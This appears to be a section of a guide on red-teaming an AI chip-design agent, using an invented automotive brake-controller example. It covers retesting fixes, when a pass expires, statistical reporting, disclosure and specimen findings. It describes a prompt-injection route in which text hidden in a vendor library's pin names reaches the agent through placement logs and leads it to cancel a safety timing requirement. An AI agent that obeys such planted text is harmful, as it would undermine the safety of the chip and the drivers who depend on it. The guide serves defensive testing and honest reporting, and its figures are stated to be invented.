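The original brake-controller pipeline would have failed. In the invented results, the agent lost the requirement in 6% of attacked runs, and signoff missed 11 of 12 such attacks. The pipeline would have passed under a rule that required only an average rate below 10%.

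### Retesting a fix

Suppose the hostile-program test reveals the timing exception in the placement script. The team stops the final timing check from loading that script and repeats the attack, which now fails. The failure shows that the team closed one route. The testers should then learn exactly what changed and look for a way around it, such as another script that the timing check still loads.

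If the fix changes the agent's instructions or adds a text filter, the team needs to run new campaigns from scratch, because an attacker may get past the fix with different wording. The team also needs to rerun the clean twins, because a filter that blocks the attack might also block the vendor's legitimate advice.

Repeated retesting gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. Take the weakness that five campaigns miss 8% of the time. If the team makes five ineffective fixes and runs five campaigns after each, the chance that at least one round comes out clean is

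$$1-(1-0.6^5)^5 \approx 33\%.$$

The rule can limit the chance of a lucky pass by doubling the number of campaigns after each failed round. With 5, 10 and then 20 campaigns, the total chance stays near 8%. Doubling soon requires more campaigns than a team can run, which is a good reason to redesign the pipeline after two failed fixes instead of trying a third.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies to the version that the team tested. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating red-team exercises, especially after structural changes to the application. For the brake controller, these events should void the pass until the team has finished the listed tests:

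| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | All except the handmade signoff changes |
| A new tool or permission | The hostile-program test, clean twins and campaigns that target the tool |
| A new channel, such as drawings or support messages | Campaigns through that channel, and clean twins |
| A new data source | Campaigns using retrieved text, or backdoor tests if the data trained a component |
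| A change to signoff scripts or protected files | The hostile-program test and the handmade changes |
| A new attack that defeats similar agents | Campaigns that adapt it to this pipeline |

If the agent uses a hosted model, the team can run a small fixed set of attacks and clean tasks every morning and treat an unexplained shift in the results as a sign that the model has changed. Stable results don't prove the model is unchanged, so a fixed version is safer where the provider offers one.

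Some changes needn't void the pass if the team planned for them. The AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" similarly excludes changes that the provider foresaw in its original assessment. The brake team might approve in advance any new blocks that use the same libraries and resemble the blocks in the test.

When an event voids the pass, the agent should stop editing the real design until the tests are complete. Engineers can keep its earlier work if they compare the requirements with $C_0$ again before tape-out. The pass should also expire, perhaps after six months, because attackers' methods improve even when the pipeline stays the same. The expiry date shouldn't fall in the last week before tape-out, when the team will be under the most pressure to skip the retest.

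## Reporting the results

The people who approve the pipeline for deployment may not have run the tests, and the carmaker that buys the chip almost certainly didn't, so they have to judge a claimed pass from what the red team writes down. AI developers' published reports often give too little information for that. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine gave enough information to tell how closely related the trials were.

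### The system, the exclusions and the definition of success

The team should first identify the frozen version of the pipeline it tested. It should then give the scope and pass rule as they stood before testing, with dates, and the attack budget the testers actually used. If the testers spent 190 of the 320 hours allowed, the team should report the 190 hours.

A red-teaming report should give a reason for any evidence it leaves out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI companies' reports on the risks of models they use in-house, because readers can't otherwise distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap. In the paper's example, the evaluation organisation METR stated that GPT-5's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. For the false delay in the .lib file, the brake team's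 report should state whether the person who checks incoming libraries has checked this one.

The team also has to define what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria from an earlier dataset or judge without stating them. In an experiment that scored the same model outputs with eight evaluators, the attack success rate changed with the evaluator and the cutoff. In one comparison, these choices also changed which model looked more robust. The experiment was small, with two models, two attacks and one set of prompts. Still, a layout team could easily create the same confusion by counting edits to the agent's working copy as successes in one table and requirements missing at the final timing check in another.

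### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a team completes for each type of harm and each model. The table covers the most important fields. All the brake-controller figures are invented.

| Field | Brake-controller entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A timing requirement missing at the final check, caused by an informed supplier |
| Unit of trial | One adaptive campaign from a fresh start, with up to 160 runs |
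| Trials and successes | 1 success in 5 campaigns before the fixes, 0 in 10 after them |
| Upper 95% bound | 26% per campaign after the fixes |
| Positive control, $q_1$ | Testers found the weakness in 9 of 10 campaigns, a lower bound of 61% |
| Success against an acceptable system, $q_0$ | Assumed to be at most 50%, not measured |
| Evidence from the clean result | The odds that the pipeline is unsafe fall by a factor of about 11 |
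| Evidence the decision requires | A factor of 10, if an unsafe deployment costs 100 times as much as a delay and the starting odds are 1 to 10 |
| New kinds of attack | Two of the ten campaigns used drawings, and none used support messages |

The factor of 11 comes from cautious values for $q_1$ and $q_0$. If the team used 90% and 10% instead, the same ten clean campaigns would appear to cut the odds by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Readers therefore need the control's exact count and the reason for the assumed $q_0$.

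Readers also need the starting odds. If the odds were even before testing, the test results would have to shift them by a factor of 100 to support the decision, and ten clean campaigns would shift them by much less. A sceptical reader can redo that calculation only if the team publishes its assumptions.

For related trials, Kaur asks for the Clopper-Pearson bound on the actual counts and a second bound that accounts for how the trials are related. The template's formula for the effective number of trials is flawed because it defines $m$ as the number of responses per prompt, but elsewhere in the paper $m$ is the size of a family of related prompts. A team that ran each passage once would enter 1, and the formula would show no loss of information even if each group of ten passages reworded a single one. The team should report the size of each family separately.

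One field asks for the strongest claim the evidence supports. Kaur gives the number of clean, independent trials needed for each claim, assuming that the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one:

| Claim | Unsafe rate of 1% | Unsafe rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate has a stated 95% upper bound | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 |
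| A system at the unsafe rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 |

With 520 clean trials, a team worried about a 1% rate can claim a tenfold reduction in the odds, but a team worried about a 0.01% rate can claim only an upper bound of about 0.57%. Kaur's last field records whether the rate that matters is too low for any practical test to rule out. For the brake controller it probably is, so the team should say that its case depends mainly on the protected timing requirements.

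### The Claude 2 disclosure

Anthropic's 2023 disclosure on Claude 2, now a historical example, reports that 4 of 328 prompts were flagged but gives no count of harmful responses. The result still supports an estimate of the share of prompts that would be flagged, for which Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Readers can only work out a range for the rate of harmful responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If it flagged every prompt that produced at least one harmful response, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic reported that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so the five responses to a prompt were not independent.

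A layout team that runs 50 passages five times each might report only that four passages worked or that nine runs failed. These counts measure different things, and neither gives the success rate of the best passage. If the team lists the result of every run beside its passage, readers can calculate all three figures.

### Details of the design flow

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of 115 chip-design agents, list the experimental details that design papers should preserve. They had reproducible research in mind, so their list contains nothing about attackers, but a red team needs most of it too:

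- the set of test designs and how many there were
- the main input and output, where the supporting files came from, and which of them the agent could see
- the model, its sampling settings and the limit on repeated attempts
- the design tool, the manufacturing kit (the factory's files describing its process), the timing constraints and the random seeds
- the results of checks and the quality of the final design, with the variation between runs
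- the model calls, tokens, tool calls, running time and human interventions

Without these details, another team may be unable to tell a failed attack from a different experiment. With a new random seed, a placement tool can produce a different layout in which the signal from the memory happens to arrive on time. Liu and colleagues also warn that an outdated constraint file or a mismatched library can cause timing violations even when the main design file is correct.

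It is easy to forget to report human interventions. If an engineer answered the agent's questions in 12 of 100 runs, those 12 runs tested the agent and the engineer together, and the engineer's answers may have stopped an attack. Liu and colleagues distinguish between clarifying a request, stating a preference, approving an exception and signing off a design. The team should record which of these happened, because approving an exception could authorise the change the attacker wanted.

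### Fixes

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is just for show if nobody acts on the findings. They want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one, though they accept that not everything needs fixing. If the team leaves a problem unfixed, the report should name the person who accepted the risk and give their reason.

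Claims that a fix reduced the attack success rate need more evidence than teams may expect. Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 50 runs before a fix and 0 of 50 after it. If the fix had no effect and three of the 100 runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would fall before the fix about 12% of the time. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. It's usually more convincing to explain which attack route the fix closed and how the testers tried to get around it.

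The report should keep failures from earlier versions of the pipeline. A reader who sees only ten clean campaigns will trust the pipeline more than one who also knows that the previous version failed, and that extra trust is justified only if the team understands why the fix worked.

### Full report, restricted annex and public summary

| Document | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The people deciding on deployment, the chip's safety assessor and an independent reviewer | The test design, every finding and fix, all the counts, and the case against deployment |
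| Restricted annex | Named people who need to reproduce or fix an attack | Working attack text, altered files, transcripts, and confidential factory or vendor data |
| Public summary | Customers, researchers and other design teams | The version, scope, exclusions, counts, bounds, control results and types of weakness |

Delaney and colleagues recommend that a report include the strongest arguments against its conclusion. For the brake controller, one such argument is that the same two people ran all ten campaigns and may have missed the same attack each time. The independent reviewer should also judge whether the test could have supported the claimed result. Kaur sees this judgment as the distinctive role of outside evaluators.

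They also suggest putting evidence about insider threats in a confidential annex, since details of access controls and monitoring would help a malicious employee. For the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration-test reports. A chip team must also protect commercial secrets, and even an ordinary transcript can expose them because tool logs often contain excerpts from the factory's files.

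The annex is also dangerous because it contains text that has already made the agent misbehave. If someone saves the annex in the document store that the agent searches, the agent may retrieve the text and obey it. The team should keep the annex on a system that no agent can read.

The public summary can omit the attack text and still report numbers such as how many campaigns the team ran and how often the testers found the planted weakness. These numbers would be of little use to an attacker, but a summary like "We found and fixed a small number of issues" leaves them out.

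### Notifying suppliers

A weakness in one pipeline may affect many others that use the same model or tools. Majumdar and colleagues therefore recommend coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the organisations that can fix a problem before publishing the details. They describe coordination centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". They also want standard forms for reporting flaws and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

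For a layout agent, the right recipient depends on the weakness:

| Weakness | Whom to notify | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys text in library files | The model's developer | The type of attack, test files without confidential data, and the success rate |
| A tool copies vendors' text into its logs, or loads an unexpected script | The tool's maintainers | The version, the settings and a harmless example |
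| A real delivery contains hostile text | The vendor's security contact, and the design teams using that delivery | The file's checksum and the affected passage |

Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer smoothly to AI systems, whose behaviour is partly random. If an attack works in 2% of runs, a supplier who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it work, and may dismiss the bug report. The team should therefore say how many runs it took to see the problem.

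The hostile delivery needs the most care. In a normal exercise, the red team writes the planted text, so the memory vendor has done nothing wrong. But if the team finds such text in an original file, someone at the vendor may have put it there, and a message to the usual sales contact could warn the attacker. The team should preserve the file before contacting someone outside the group that prepared the delivery.

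### How much to publish

Publishing details lets other design teams test for the same weakness. It also helps attackers, and a model developer may have no quick fix. Deciding when to publish is harder for chips, because a team that learns of a problem a week after tape-out can't patch its layout.

Defenders and attackers need different information. A team that used a similar agent can find out whether a finished chip is affected by comparing the timing requirements at its final check with the approved set. For this, the team needs to know the harmful outcome and the channel, but not the planted sentence.

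Withholding the injected sentence gives limited protection. Nasr and colleagues showed that automated search often finds working attacks quickly, so an attacker with a copy of the pipeline could probably write a new attack. Withholding the sentence is a bigger obstacle for a supplier who never sees the agent's responses.

On balance, the team should publish the type of weakness and a way to check for damage, but confine working attacks to the annex. Before publishing, it should notify suppliers and any design teams close to tape-out. If a supplier does nothing, the team shouldn't wait indefinitely, because other companies may be sending affected layouts to the factory.

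### A specimen finding

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams traditionally described weaknesses and how to exploit them, and that reporting success rates has become common more recently. A useful finding includes both the description and the success rate. All the figures in this example finding are invented.

| Part | Supported by the evidence | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Text in a pin name from the memory's library files reached the agent through a placement log. The agent then added a timing exception that cancelled the limit between the memory and the braking logic | The agent had a minor problem with unusual pin names |
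| Frequency | On three unseen blocks, the same text caused this in 6 of 100 runs. It happened in 0 of 100 runs with the original files | The agent resisted 94% of attacks |
| Severity | Level 4: five of the six altered designs passed signoff and the engineer's review | Signoff provides a further layer of protection |
| Fixes | The log now replaces pin names with neutral labels, and the final timing check no longer loads placement scripts | The team has fixed the problem |
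| Retest | The original text failed in all 100 runs. Testers who knew about the fixes found no other route in ten new campaigns | The agent is immune to text in tool logs |

The 94% figure is arithmetically correct, but it describes one piece of text that a vendor could reuse. If the agent read that text in 40 independent runs and its edits carried over from each run to the next, the chance of at least one successful injection would be 92%.

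### A specimen overall statement

These figures are also invented.

| Supported by the evidence | Overclaims |
|---|---|
| Version 7 of the pipeline meets the pass rule that the team fixed before testing. The previous version failed, because one of five campaigns removed a timing requirement and signoff missed it. After two fixes, two testers with a working copy of the pipeline ran ten new campaigns and found no such attack. They found the weakness in 9 of 10 control campaigns. For a vendor with the same skill and access who makes one comparable effort, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 26%. The decision to deploy therefore relies mainly on the protected timing requirements, which a hostile program with the agent's permissions could not change or cancel, and on signoff, which stopped all 60 harmful changes made by hand. The team did not test the language model for backdoors.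 The pass expires after six months, or earlier if the pipeline changes. | The pipeline is secure against prompt injection. In 1,600 attack runs, the agent did not remove a single timing requirement from the final design. The failure rate is therefore below 0.2% with 95% confidence, and the brake controller's layout is safe. |

The 0.2% in the overclaiming version comes from treating every run in the ten campaigns as an independent trial. That version also omits the earlier failure and generalizes from a test of one memory vendor's attacks to all prompt injection and the safety of the whole layout.
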